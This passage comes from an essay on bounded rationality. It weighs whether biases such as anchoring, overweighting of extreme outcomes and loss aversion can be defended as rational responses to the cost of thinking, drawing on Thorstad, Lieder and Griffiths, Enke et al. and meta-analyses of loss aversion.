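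The rule therefore works only if others can observe it. Heller and Winter show that only game-by-game play is stable when players can't see each other's rules at all. A shop that refuses every late return, however good the excuse, may benefit in a similar way, because its customers learn to return things on time. The accounting treats this benefit as a negative later cost. An observable rule can also hurt the person who follows it, since a phone company has little reason to offer a discount to a customer who always renews without asking.

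### Rational rules and irrational acts

Even the best available rule will sometimes lead a person to do something foolish. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the problem of rational irrationality. His example is a satisficer booking a hotel room for a conference. She takes the first room she finds that is under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent room at $100 with a good rewards programme because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range. Her method ignores everything that isn't on her list, treats $149 and $100 as equally good, and doesn't let a low price make up for an extra mile. It may still be a sensible way to book hotels, but she had more reason to take the $100 room and would probably agree if someone pointed this out.

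The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, which most philosophers would like to avoid. He wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

One way to avoid it is to judge only procedures. Simon took this view with his notion of procedural rationality, and most theorists of bounded rationality have followed him. On this view, if satisficing was a rational way to choose a room, then booking the room it led to was rational too.

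Thorstad's objection uses a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad cites evidence that people sense the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less sure than on a version without a tempting wrong answer. They may also have a sensible policy about when to check a quick answer, because checking every one would take too much effort and any less thorough policy will let some mistakes through. If someone then bets money on 10 cents, anyone who judges only procedures has to call the bet rational because it came from a sensible policy. Thorstad thinks the policy was rational but the quick reasoning and the bet were not.

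A defender could reply that the quick reasoning was itself a bad procedure. But then a good procedure and a bad one both produced the bet, and the defender needs a way to decide which one determines whether the bet was rational. The two seem to merit separate verdicts, which is close to Thorstad's own view.

The opposite approach is to judge only acts, as the classical theory does, so that the booking was a mistake however she arrived at it. The philosopher Michael Slote also focuses on acts but lowers the standard, so that an act is right if it is good enough. This would excuse the hotel booking, but it excuses too much. Slote describes a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty, and on his view she does nothing wrong. Thorstad doesn't see how turning down free money can be rational, since she could at least give it to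 charity. He adds that people who learn they have booked the wrong room or borrowed too much usually want to change the choice rather than insist that it was good enough.

Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, is to judge acts and procedures separately, each by whether it was the best available. The time and effort of thinking count when we compare ways of choosing a room, but not when we compare the rooms. The satisficer therefore used a rational procedure but made an irrational booking, which is consistent because one verdict is about the procedure and the other is about the act. On this view, calling a choice globally rational is shorthand for praising the procedure behind it.

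To compare these replies, suppose the satisficer has the $100 room on her screen and notices that her list would exclude it, even though she would prefer it. She has already done the thinking that the list was supposed to save her. If we judge only acts, she should book the room, which seems right, but we have no way to say that the list was a good idea. If we judge the act and the list separately, she should still book the room, and whether to use the same list next time is a separate question.

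If we judge only procedures, the answer depends on how we describe the procedure. She can't book the room if her rule is "follow the list", but she can if it is "follow the list unless something clearly better turns up", which takes hardly any more effort. So someone who judges only procedures can reach the right answer here if they allow exceptions. But the person with the warranties would do badly if they made an exception and bought a warranty whenever it looked clearly better than nothing, because most of those impressions are wrong. The satisficer's impression is much more reliable because the price and the distance are both on the screen.

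Exceptions also cause trouble when other people rely on the rule. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a discussion of Thorstad's later book, Jeremy Shipley describes a magistrate dealing with harmful hate speech. Punishing the speech might be the best act, while the best general principle of justice might forbid it. The magistrate can't both punish the speech and follow the principle, and judging the act and the principle separately doesn't settle which to choose. Counting the damage to public trust as a consequence of the act removes part of the conflict. But if nobody would ever learn of the exception, punishing the speech could still have better consequences than following the principle. Shipley leaves open whether a moral theory should resolve such dilemmas or only reveal them.

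Z Quanbeck raises a different objection in the same discussion. If only the best procedure is rational, hardly anyone thinks rationally, because there is nearly always something more valuable to think about than celebrity gossip or hotel rooms. A mental shortcut can give fairly accurate answers for little effort without being the best use of a person's mind. Thorstad replies that good options are often easy to find even when the best one isn't, and that we could treat rationality as a matter of degree. The idea of degrees helps with judging everyday habits, because we usually want to compare a habit with a few realistic alternatives.

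### Deciding how to decide

Comparing procedures takes thought too. Before choosing a phone plan, a person can choose between studying old bills and asking a friend. They can also think about how to make that choice, then about how to do that thinking, with no obvious place to stop. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) expresses this regress in terms of utility. If an option has utility U and evaluating it costs C, a person who accounts for thinking should maximize U − C. But working out U − C has its own cost, which they should also subtract, and working out the new total adds another cost.

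Deciding whether to think more about a choice can easily take longer than the extra thinking itself. Checking an old bill takes ten minutes, but most people would need much longer to calculate the value of checking it. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three basic problems of deciding how to think are computationally hard, including how to divide thinking time among several tasks.

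Some theorists have looked for a point where the regress settles. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed that adding levels, typically uncountably many, eventually leads to a limit that includes every option for acting or thinking. A rational person would then take the best option in that limit. Philippe Mongin looked instead for a level above which all further deliberation leads to the same act. Thorstad doubts that real people face such problems. He also notes that Mongin's solution exists only if the person's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the circumstances. Deliberating that way would usually be irrational because it ignores the evidence.

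The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people stop at some level and satisfice. Everyone does this in practice, but Thorstad objects that it doesn't explain why stopping is rational. Satisficing requires an aspiration level, and choosing one can take as much thought as any other decision.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on the design of computer programs, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer do the optimizing. The designer looks for the program that would do best on a given machine in a given environment, so the program doesn't have to justify how it thinks while it is running. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies, although philosophers made that move because of conflicts between individuals and society, not because the right act was hard to compute.

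People have no designer to choose their methods, but learning can partly replace one. Callaway and colleagues treat stopping as one more action a program can take, alongside computations that each carry a fixed penalty. A program that has learned from practice when stopping is worthwhile doesn't have to work it out each time. Similarly, someone who has bought dozens of train tickets knows when to stop comparing fares without having chosen a method.

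Other procedures may have evolved without anyone choosing them. Aumann (2025) argues in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* that people follow rules of thumb that evolved in naturally occurring situations, so the rules usually work well but may fail in contrived ones. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) makes the same argument. In a lecture reported by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann went further, calling such rules "almost always beneficial because they evolved".

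This stronger claim doesn't follow. A rule can survive because it did better than its rivals in the past, without being the best rule now. Evolution also favours whatever spreads, which may not be what the person wants. And much of modern life, such as phone contracts and credit cards, is ordinary but so new that people have had little time to evolve rules for it, biologically or even culturally. If we call a situation contrived whenever a rule fails in it, no failure could count against the theory. Evolution and learning can explain how a person acquired a procedure without an endless series of decisions, but we still have to check how well it works.

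Thorstad applies level separation here too, treating how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating as separate problems. Each can have a rational answer without anyone solving them all at once. People probably face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons at the higher ones. Even if they could, the rational response to a question twelve levels up would be not to think about it. He suggests that at the levels they do face, people often rely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, instead of reasoning about their own reasoning. This seems to dissolve the paradox, although it leaves open how well those feelings guide people.

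In practice the regress need not take much time. A rule governs many choices, so a person can spread the time spent choosing it over all of them. If someone spends an hour, worth $18, choosing a rule for a hundred purchases, this adds 18 cents to each. If they spend a tenth as much checking how they choose rules, a tenth of that on the next level, and so on, the total never exceeds $20, however many levels there are. A commenter called gjm on jimrandomh's post suggests simply stopping the regress wherever it feels right and checking now and then that the stopping points are sensible.

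### When the defence is fair

Someone who has made a bad choice may say that they were following a good rule. To judge this defence, we need to know what the rule was, which choices it covers and what other rules the person could have followed. The defence fails if a rule that takes no more time or effort to follow would have done better.

This test doesn't require an estimate of how burdensome thinking is. A defender can excuse almost any neglect, as with the unread phone bills, by assuming that thinking is burdensome enough. That assumption doesn't help if the better rule takes no more thought than the one the person used. Slote's house seller fails the test because asking for the higher price is no harder than asking for the lower one.

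The person who refuses every warranty may fail it too. Suppose eight of the hundred offers are for laptops, and four of the five good warranties are among them. Buying only the laptop warranties would lose $160 instead of $200 and take no noticeable extra thought. Someone who knew they often broke laptops can't defend refusing every warranty by pointing out that deciding on each offer separately would be worse.

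The better rule has to be one the person could have found with what they knew at the time. A washing machine that breaks down after someone refused the warranty doesn't show that refusing was a bad rule. The effort of finding and learning a new rule also counts against switching to it. But once a person has noticed that their rule is failing and knows a better one, they have already done most of that work. The satisficer can defend passing up the $100 room if she never noticed the problem, but not if she saw it and followed her list anyway.

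A more demanding rule can also defeat the defence if its savings outweigh the extra thought. In the first section, the person who glanced at all hundred purchases did worse overall than one who compared carefully when a lot was at stake. This comparison requires putting a value on the effort of thinking, and that value must be set independently of the choice in dispute. The defender also can't pick the set of choices to suit the verdict. Glancing may do well on average over all purchases, but that doesn't justify glancing at a two-year contract if the person can easily tell contracts from groceries.

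Thorstad's hardest example is a mother whose attention is so taken up by her job and by worrying about how to pay for food, electricity and her children's education that she borrows too much. She can't repay the loan, and the family loses its home. Thorstad holds that she divided her attention rationally but that the loan was irrational, and that her family can blame her for it. The blame doesn't obviously follow, since people can make a serious mistake without being at fault. We ask whether she could have followed another rule that took no more attention, such as never borrowing more than she could repay from next month's wages. Her way of borrowing has no global defence if that rule would have kept the family housed and fed, but the defence may hold if the rule would have left them without food or electricity, even though the loan led to the loss of their home.

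## Testing whether a bias follows from costly thinking

Psychologists sometimes defend a common bias as the by-product of a good rule that saves thought. Almost any error saves some thought, so this defence needs a test. Lieder and Griffiths propose one called resource-rational analysis. They complain that researchers often blame biases on limited minds without saying what the limits are or how they lead to the errors.

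The researcher first describes the problem people have to solve, such as estimating a number. The researcher then lists the mental operations people could use, with the cost of each, and works out which procedure built from them does best once the cost of thinking is subtracted. Finally, the researcher compares this procedure with what people do and, if the two differ, revises the description of the problem or the list of operations and tries again.

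People don't have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have already given people good, though imperfect, procedures for most everyday decisions.

The analysis ends when the predictions are accurate enough, or when the assumptions are so realistic that there is no good reason to change them again. If people still behave quite differently from the predictions in the second case, the researcher should conclude that they are not making the best use of their resources. Without this second stopping point, a researcher could keep revising the assumptions until every bias looked rational.

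### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated how many countries there were, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. This effect is called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they saw and adjust their estimate, but stop too soon.

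Stopping early may be sensible if adjusting takes effort. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a person starts from 60. Each adjustment halves the remaining error and takes $0.60 worth of effort, and each unit of error costs $0.10.

| Adjustments | Estimate | Cost of the error | Cost of adjusting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | $4.00 | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 | 80 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.60 |
| 2 | 90 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
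| 3 | 95 | $0.50 | $1.80 | $2.30 |
| 4 | 97.5 | $0.25 | $2.40 | $2.65 |

A third adjustment would take $0.60 worth of effort to save $0.50, so it makes sense to stop after two. That leaves the estimate 10 units too close to the anchor. Someone who started from 140 would stop at 110 for the same reason.

Real people don't know how far off their estimates are, or they could go straight to the answer. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of Lieder's doctoral dissertation, describes a more realistic model. A person makes a series of partly random adjustments that would eventually lead to the best possible estimate, but stops after the number that minimizes the average combined cost of error and time. In one simulation, the anchor no longer mattered after 250 adjustments, but the best number of adjustments was so small that the estimates were still biased towards the anchor.

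The model predicts that the bias will change with the costs. In the example, if each unit of error cost $0.20, a third adjustment would be worthwhile and the error would fall to 5. If each adjustment cost $1.20 instead, the person should stop after one, with an error of 20.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested both predictions. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten earlier departures, then predicted when a passenger would get on the bus. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second of thought, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, gave no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the answers. In the second, 43 people first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time, which served as the anchor. The table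 shows how far predictions moved from the estimated anchor towards the actual departure time.

| What cost points | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people adjusted their estimates more when they lost points for errors and less when they lost points for taking time, as the model predicts. Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchoring might not be a cognitive bias after all.

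The experiments give good evidence about the direction of these changes, but they can't show that people stopped at the right point. In the first experiment, so little money was at stake that almost any early stop is easy to defend. A hundred points were worth one cent, so each unit of error cost a tenth of a cent. Anyone who valued their time at $10 an hour would have lost more by thinking for one more second than by being two units off.

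The percentages also measure more than anchoring. The departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too late a time for the earliest buses and too early a time for the latest. In the example timetable the buses were 20 minutes apart, so the high and low anchors would have been 20 minutes apart too. If people had adjusted only about 30% of the way from these anchors, their average predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by two. Lieder and colleagues point out that they tested only two levels of each cost, so people may simply have switched between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

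Other evidence is less favourable. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no sign that a time limit strengthens anchoring. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor that was either twice or half the true length. Those with a time limit took a median of 124 seconds and the others took 266, but the anchors did not affect the time-limited group significantly more.

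These studies don't quite test the same model. A deadline may make people adjust faster instead of stopping earlier, and the participants got no reward for accuracy. The group with the time limit also didn't report feeling more rushed. Still, the simplest version of the theory, in which less time leaves estimates closer to the anchor, did not hold in any of the four studies.

Researchers also disagree about when people adjust. Epley and Gilovich argued in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that people adjust from anchors they come up with themselves, but not from uncertain ones that someone else provides. The second bus experiment suggests that people adjust from both. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to replicate a later study by Epley and Gilovich. One failed and the other had mixed results.

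### Extreme outcomes

People also give a lot of weight to unlikely but extreme outcomes, such as a terrorist attack or a lottery win. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) attributes this to people having time to imagine only a few outcomes.

Suppose a $20 raffle ticket has a 1% chance of winning $1,020, so that on average it loses $9.80. If someone imagines only two draws, with wins coming to mind one time in a hundred, they will almost always imagine losing twice and ignore the prize. Lieder and colleagues derive a better way to choose what to imagine. Each outcome should come to mind with a frequency proportional to

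**probability × distance between the outcome's utility and the average utility**

If utility is simply money, a win is $1,009.80 above the average and a loss is $10.20 below it. Multiplying these by their probabilities, 1% and 99%, gives 10.1 in both cases, so the person should imagine winning half the time. To correct for this, they give each imagined win a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each imagined loss a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If they imagine two draws and get one of each, the weighted average is −$9.80. But a quarter of the time both draws will be wins. The correction then has no effect, and the person buys a bad ticket because it seems to be worth $1,000.

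The model also predicts that, in memory and judgement, people should overestimate how often an event happens in proportion to how extreme it is. Lieder reports an experiment that confirmed this. The model differs from the idea that people overrate rare events because it predicts that common events should be overrepresented too if they are extreme.

However, the formula is best only for a person who imagines many cases. In the raffle example, using it with two cases gives an average squared error about fifty times as large as imagining wins and losses at their true frequencies. The formula is more accurate only with eleven or more cases. This fits poorly with a theory about limited time, especially since Vul and colleagues found that people may often rely on one or a few samples.

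Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, make this objection and propose a rival model, which they call metacognitive because the mind takes into account how many cases it has time for. They multiply the frequency in the original formula by

**√(1 + 1/(d√n))**

where d is the outcome's distance from the average and n is the number of cases. With many cases the factor is close to 1 and the two models agree. With few cases, ordinary outcomes come to mind more often than in the original. Using only two cases, the rival model reproduces a well-known pattern in which people's willingness to take risks depends on the probability of the outcome and on whether it is a gain or a loss. The original model did so only partly, until Lieder and colleagues added random noise to the utilities.

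The rival formula has its own problem, because its result depends on the unit used to measure utility. In the raffle example with two cases, a person should imagine winning 49% of the time if we measure in dollars, but 13% of the time if we measure in thousands of dollars. Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one unit to another. A researcher could choose whichever unit best fits people's behaviour, but that adds an assumption unrelated to the cost of thinking.

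### Raising the stakes

A sharper test is to make errors much more expensive. If each unit of error in the anchoring example cost $10 instead of $0.10, the person should make nine adjustments instead of two. That would leave an error of less than a tenth of a unit, so the bias should practically disappear.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the stakes about a hundredfold in an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a standard bonus of about $1.30 for a right answer, while others could earn about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. The tasks included puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. In the base-rate task, students estimated how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The correct answer was about 8%, because the disease is rare, but most people guess much higher.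 In the card task, students chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. They did the base-rate and card tasks in both an abstract and a more intuitive version.

| Task | Extra time at high stakes | Right at standard stakes | Right at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting puzzles | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | 33% |
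| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students put in more effort when the stakes were high, but only their improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but it could not rule out an improvement of up to 18 points on the intuitive base-rate task.

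To test anchoring, Enke and colleagues used the students' phone numbers and years of birth to generate an anchor near 20 or near 80. The students then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. At standard stakes, each extra unit in the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 on average. At high stakes it raised them by 0.51, although students spent 24% longer on the question. Enke and colleagues therefore reject the explanation of anchoring as a rational use of limited time.

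The result surprised experts too. Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict it, and the average forecast was that performance would improve by about 25% from standard to high stakes.

### What a defender can answer

Students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right, but even this small improvement would have been worth the time. The bonus depended on one of two questions, chosen at random, so an extra percentage point on one question was worth half of 1% of $130, or 65 cents. That is $39 an hour, for students with a median income of about $120 a month. They had up to 100 minutes for the experiment, and none of them used it all. If the extra minutes caused the improvement, the cost of thinking can't justify stopping so soon.

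However, the one-point figure is only a correlation. Another minute may not have helped a student with the wrong approach at all, which is the explanation Enke and colleagues favour. Someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with the accuracy of a test is unlikely to find out by rereading the question. But a student can check the tempting answer to a puzzle with a single sum, which may be why performance on the puzzles improved.

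This seems the best reply to the Nairobi results, but it changes the explanation. The students made mistakes because they lacked a method, not because they were saving effort. Whether it was rational to lack the method depends on how hard it would have been to learn and how often they would have used it, and the experiment measured neither.

Another reply is that people acquire their procedures over many decisions and don't redesign them for a single experiment. In the bus experiments, people practised and received feedback after every prediction, while the students in Nairobi answered just two questions for money. Lieder describes experiments in which people learned to think more if they had at first thought too little, and less if they had thought too much. If the reply is right, researchers should find that anchoring fades when people repeatedly face high stakes and see their errors. But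 the reply also implies that people may be badly prepared for important but rare decisions, such as taking out a first mortgage.

For anchoring, the defender can point out that students earned the bonus only if they came within two units of the right answer, so reducing an error from 30 to 15 earned them nothing. Many probably also knew too little about the distance to Jupiter to get close, however much they adjusted. A fairer test of the model would use questions people know something about and a payment that rises steadily with accuracy.

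Overconfidence may also have played a part. Students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, for both the puzzles and the card tasks. This could explain why they stopped thinking, but they would then have been misjudging the value of more thought rather than responding well to its cost.

### Weak responses and shortcuts

Limited thinking can also make people respond too weakly to the facts that should determine their choice. Suppose someone ought to save $100 a month when the interest rate is 1% and $500 when it is 5%, but finds it hard to work out the right amount. They might start from a habitual $300 and move only 60% of the way towards the amount they calculate. They would then save $180 at the low rate and $420 at the high one, a difference of $240 instead of $400.

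In *Behavioral Attenuation* (2024), Enke, Graeber and colleagues looked for this pattern in 31 experiments with 8,200 people. Other experts proposed 20 of the tasks, which ranged from saving and effort at work to forecasting and cooperation. After deciding, participants stated the chance that they had not chosen the best option, a measure called cognitive uncertainty. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less certain responded more weakly to the facts. When this uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%, the response fell by a third on average. In every task with an objectively correct answer, the average response was weaker than it should have been.

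Preferences alone don't explain this well. A person may have good reasons to save nearly the same amount at any interest rate, but those reasons wouldn't explain why such people also doubt that they have chosen well. People also responded more strongly when the problem was easy. For example, nobody needs to calculate how hard to work for a wage of zero, and changes in the wage affected people's effort more when the wage was near zero than when it was higher.

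Responding weakly can be sensible when a calculation is unreliable, as when the adjusted predictions of monthly data use moved only part of the way towards a single month's record. If people chose how reliable to make their calculations, higher stakes should have made them more careful. But raising the incentives tenfold had no meaningful effect on their uncertainty or the strength of their response. This suggests that people were limited in what they could work out, rather than choosing to save effort.

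Unreliable calculation doesn't seem to explain every bias. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, compared a model in which people only make noisy calculations of value with one in which they also use simpler shortcuts. They ran one experiment on judging probabilities and another on the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to outcomes that are sure to happen. A combination of noise and shortcuts accounted for the results, but neither did alone. Noise alone also doesn't explain the answers to the Nairobi puzzles, because about half of them were exactly the tempting wrong one, whereas random errors would have been scattered.

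To judge whether a bias is worth having, we need to know how much effort a more careful calculation would take. If the errors come from a shortcut rather than noise, we also need to know whether the person could have noticed that the shortcut didn't suit the problem.

### Objections to the method

Critics say that resource-rational analysis lets researchers choose too many of their assumptions. In the anchoring example, each adjustment halved the error. The person would have stopped with an error of 2.5 if each adjustment had removed three quarters of the error, and 22.5 if each had removed only a quarter. A researcher who can choose the step size after seeing people's answers can explain almost any amount of anchoring.

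Defenders reply that the method sometimes shows people falling short of resource rationality. Lieder reports that people choosing among several gambles were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Lieder and Griffiths also cite research in which people judging moving dots and similar displays gathered too much evidence before deciding. The method can produce such findings at least when the researcher fixes the assumptions first. But a figure such as 88% depends on which mental operations the researcher assumes are available, because adding an easier or better one would change the standard.

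Psychologists have no agreed list of this kind. In the anchoring example, we assumed that the person had to start from the anchor. If they could start from their own rough guess, with an error of 20, they would make one adjustment and stop with the same error of 10, at a total cost of $1.60 instead of $2.20. The number on a wheel of fortune would then have no influence on them. The model explains why people stop adjusting, but not why they start from a number they know to be irrelevant. People may be unable to put the number out of their minds, but that is a separate claim about memory or attention and needs its own evidence. A researcher could ask people to write down a guess before the wheel spins and see whether the wheel still influences their final answers.

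Resource rationality also has several incompatible meanings, as Ma and Woodford stress. The Nairobi results count against theories in which each unit of information takes effort to process, but not necessarily against those in which people can process only a fixed amount. A defender of resource rationality who switches from the first kind of theory to the second after seeing the results has not explained them.

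Lieder and Griffiths respond to such worries by saying they offer a method, not a single theory or a new standard of rationality. They repeat this in their reply to critics, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020). Yet in the summary of his dissertation, Lieder calls resource rationality a "normative standard" and uses it to argue that anchoring is rational. The more modest description of it as a method seems right. If a model fits, people behave as they would if they had certain limits and reasoned well within them. To call the behaviour rational, we also need evidence that they have those limits.

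### A checklist

The following questions help to tell an explanation of a bias from an excuse for it.

- **Where does the cost come from?** The researcher should measure it in some other behaviour, not infer it from the bias itself.
- **Can people perform the operations in the model, and is there an easier one that avoids the error?** If people could just as easily start from their own guess, the effort of adjusting doesn't excuse starting from a random number.
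- **How large should the bias be?** A model that predicts only "some error" fits nearly everything. It should give a size or a pattern, and predict new data better than a simple habit or random noise would.
- **Does the bias change with the costs?** It should shrink when errors become more expensive and grow when thinking does. If it doesn't, the defender has to say what prevents people from adapting, and test that separately.
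- **Would more thought have helped?** If not, the person lacked knowledge or skill, and we should ask how hard it would have been to acquire. If it would have helped and was worth the effort, they stopped too soon.
- **What result would have shown that the bias was irrational?** The researcher should be able to answer this before collecting the data.

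## Deriving loss aversion from limited thinking or from long-term costs

Suppose someone offers a coin toss that pays $20 on heads and costs $10 on tails. On average the toss is worth $5, but many people refuse it. This is usually taken as a sign of loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight in a choice than a gain of the same size. A person who is just undecided about the toss treats a $10 loss as seriously as a $20 gain, so the weight they put on losses, λ, is 2. In general, for an even chance of winning G or losing L that leaves the person undecided,

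**λ = G / L**

Refusing this toss costs $5 on average, so refusing it a hundred times costs $500, although the chance of losing money over all hundred tosses is less than one in 2,000. Loss aversion can be globally rational only if it has a benefit that these sums leave out, such as saving thought or avoiding later harm. Four theories offer ways to derive loss aversion from such benefits. For each, we need to check what it assumes and whether those assumptions imply a λ above 1.

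### The weight on losses in prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced loss aversion in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In expected utility theory, people value the total wealth they might end up with. In prospect theory, they value changes from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and people overweight small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version gives a gain of x dollars a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. With these figures, a person would accept a coin toss that might lose them $10 only if they could win at least about $25. The ratio of the gain to the loss, G/L, is slightly higher here than the loss aversion coefficient, λ = 2.25, because the values are curved, but for small bets most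 researchers ignore the difference.

The figure of 2.25 is the median for 25 graduate students, who were not paid for their choices. Many models of financial markets still use it.

The ratio G/L only describes which bets a person accepts. Prospect theory attributes the ratio to an extra weight on losses, but someone who weights gains and losses equally could have the same ratio for another reason, such as a dislike of betting. Many published estimates of λ could reflect either kind of cause.

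### Why curved utility can't explain it

An older explanation for refusing favourable bets is that each extra dollar adds less utility as a person gets richer. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation fails for small bets. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, whatever their wealth. Winning $11 must then add no more utility than losing $10 would take away, so a dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to them as a dollar at the bottom.

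The same is true at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh each time the person gets $21 richer. However much they win, the winnings can be worth at most

**21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231**

times what one dollar is worth to them now. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth for every $21 they lose, and by this reckoning a loss of $170 already outweighs 231 of today's dollars. The person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $170 or winning a billion. Rabin's own calculation is tighter and brings the $170 down to $100.

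Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people who refuse the small bet must have some other reason. Loss aversion avoids the absurd result because the extra weight on losses applies to changes in wealth, not to total wealth. Someone with a λ of 2 will refuse to risk losing $10 to win $11, but will risk losing $100 to win $250.

This leaves open why people would weight losses this way. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that doing so doesn't seem to be in people's interest. They cite a remark by Rabin and Richard Thaler that others can take money from loss-averse investors "with very high probability and very low risk".

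### How large and how general the effect is

The largest survey of the evidence supports a λ of about 2. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of the studies made much difference to the result. The working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), gives a median of 1.69, with about 94% of the estimates above 1.

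It also describes two earlier surveys that found smaller effects. One covered 109 estimates from consumers' choices between brands and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. In the other, Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles on bets and got an average of 1.31.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure λ. A popular method is to offer people a list of bets with the same gain and increasing losses, such as an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Researchers calculate λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses to risk. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that this list has no bets where the loss is larger than the gain. Someone who refuses every bet gets a λ of 10, and someone who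 accepts them all gets 0. People who stopped at random points would have an average λ of 3.47, even if they didn't care about losses at all.

Zeif and Yechiam first replicated earlier findings using lists of this kind. Only 23% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 1.46 (1.59 when the losses increased steadily and 1.32 when the bets came in random order). When they changed the list so that the losses ran from $4 to $8, evenly spaced around the $6 gain, 51% accepted the $6 bet and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts, a λ of 1.16 when the average loss was $40, and a λ of 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

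The balanced list has a weakness too. If people accept the better half of any list and refuse the rest, they will look neutral on a balanced list however they feel about losses. The 51% could therefore be partly a product of the list, as the 23% was. Even so, the same $6 bet can look very unattractive or acceptable depending on the bets around it, which is hard to explain with a fixed weight on losses.

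Others doubt that loss aversion was ever well established as a general rule. *Acceptable losses*, a review by the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, argues that researchers read too much into the original evidence, since early studies often found extra weight on very large losses but not on smaller ones. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) want to replace the general rule with an account of when losses matter more than gains. Part of the traditional evidence is that owners ask more for a mug than other people will pay for it. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019), which discusses such critiques, notes that inertia could also explain this. Zeif and Yechiam found that people who overvalued their possessions in this way were only slightly more loss averse when betting.

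People also seem to avoid losses in some tasks and not in others. In *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience*, Seidler had people learn about lotteries by sampling their outcomes instead of reading a description. They gave losses no extra weight when they valued a single lottery, but when they chose between two lotteries with the same average, they preferred the one that couldn't lose money.

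A recent American experiment found a similar preference for avoiding any loss. Wagner (2026) reports in *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy* that Lisa Posey and her colleagues gave 228 people $17 each and a series of choices between two gambles. Each gamble had a 75% chance of its better outcome. In one example, people could win or lose $7 on the first gamble, while the second started at winning nothing or losing $7 and improved a dollar at a time. People were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the second gamble when they could lose money on it, and many switched to it as soon as they couldn't.

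In the example, a person with a λ of 2, who counts losses double, should switch when the second gamble offers a $5 gain or a $2 loss, because the first gamble has the larger possible loss. Someone who waits until no loss is possible is avoiding any loss, however small, which isn't quite what a λ of 2 predicts.

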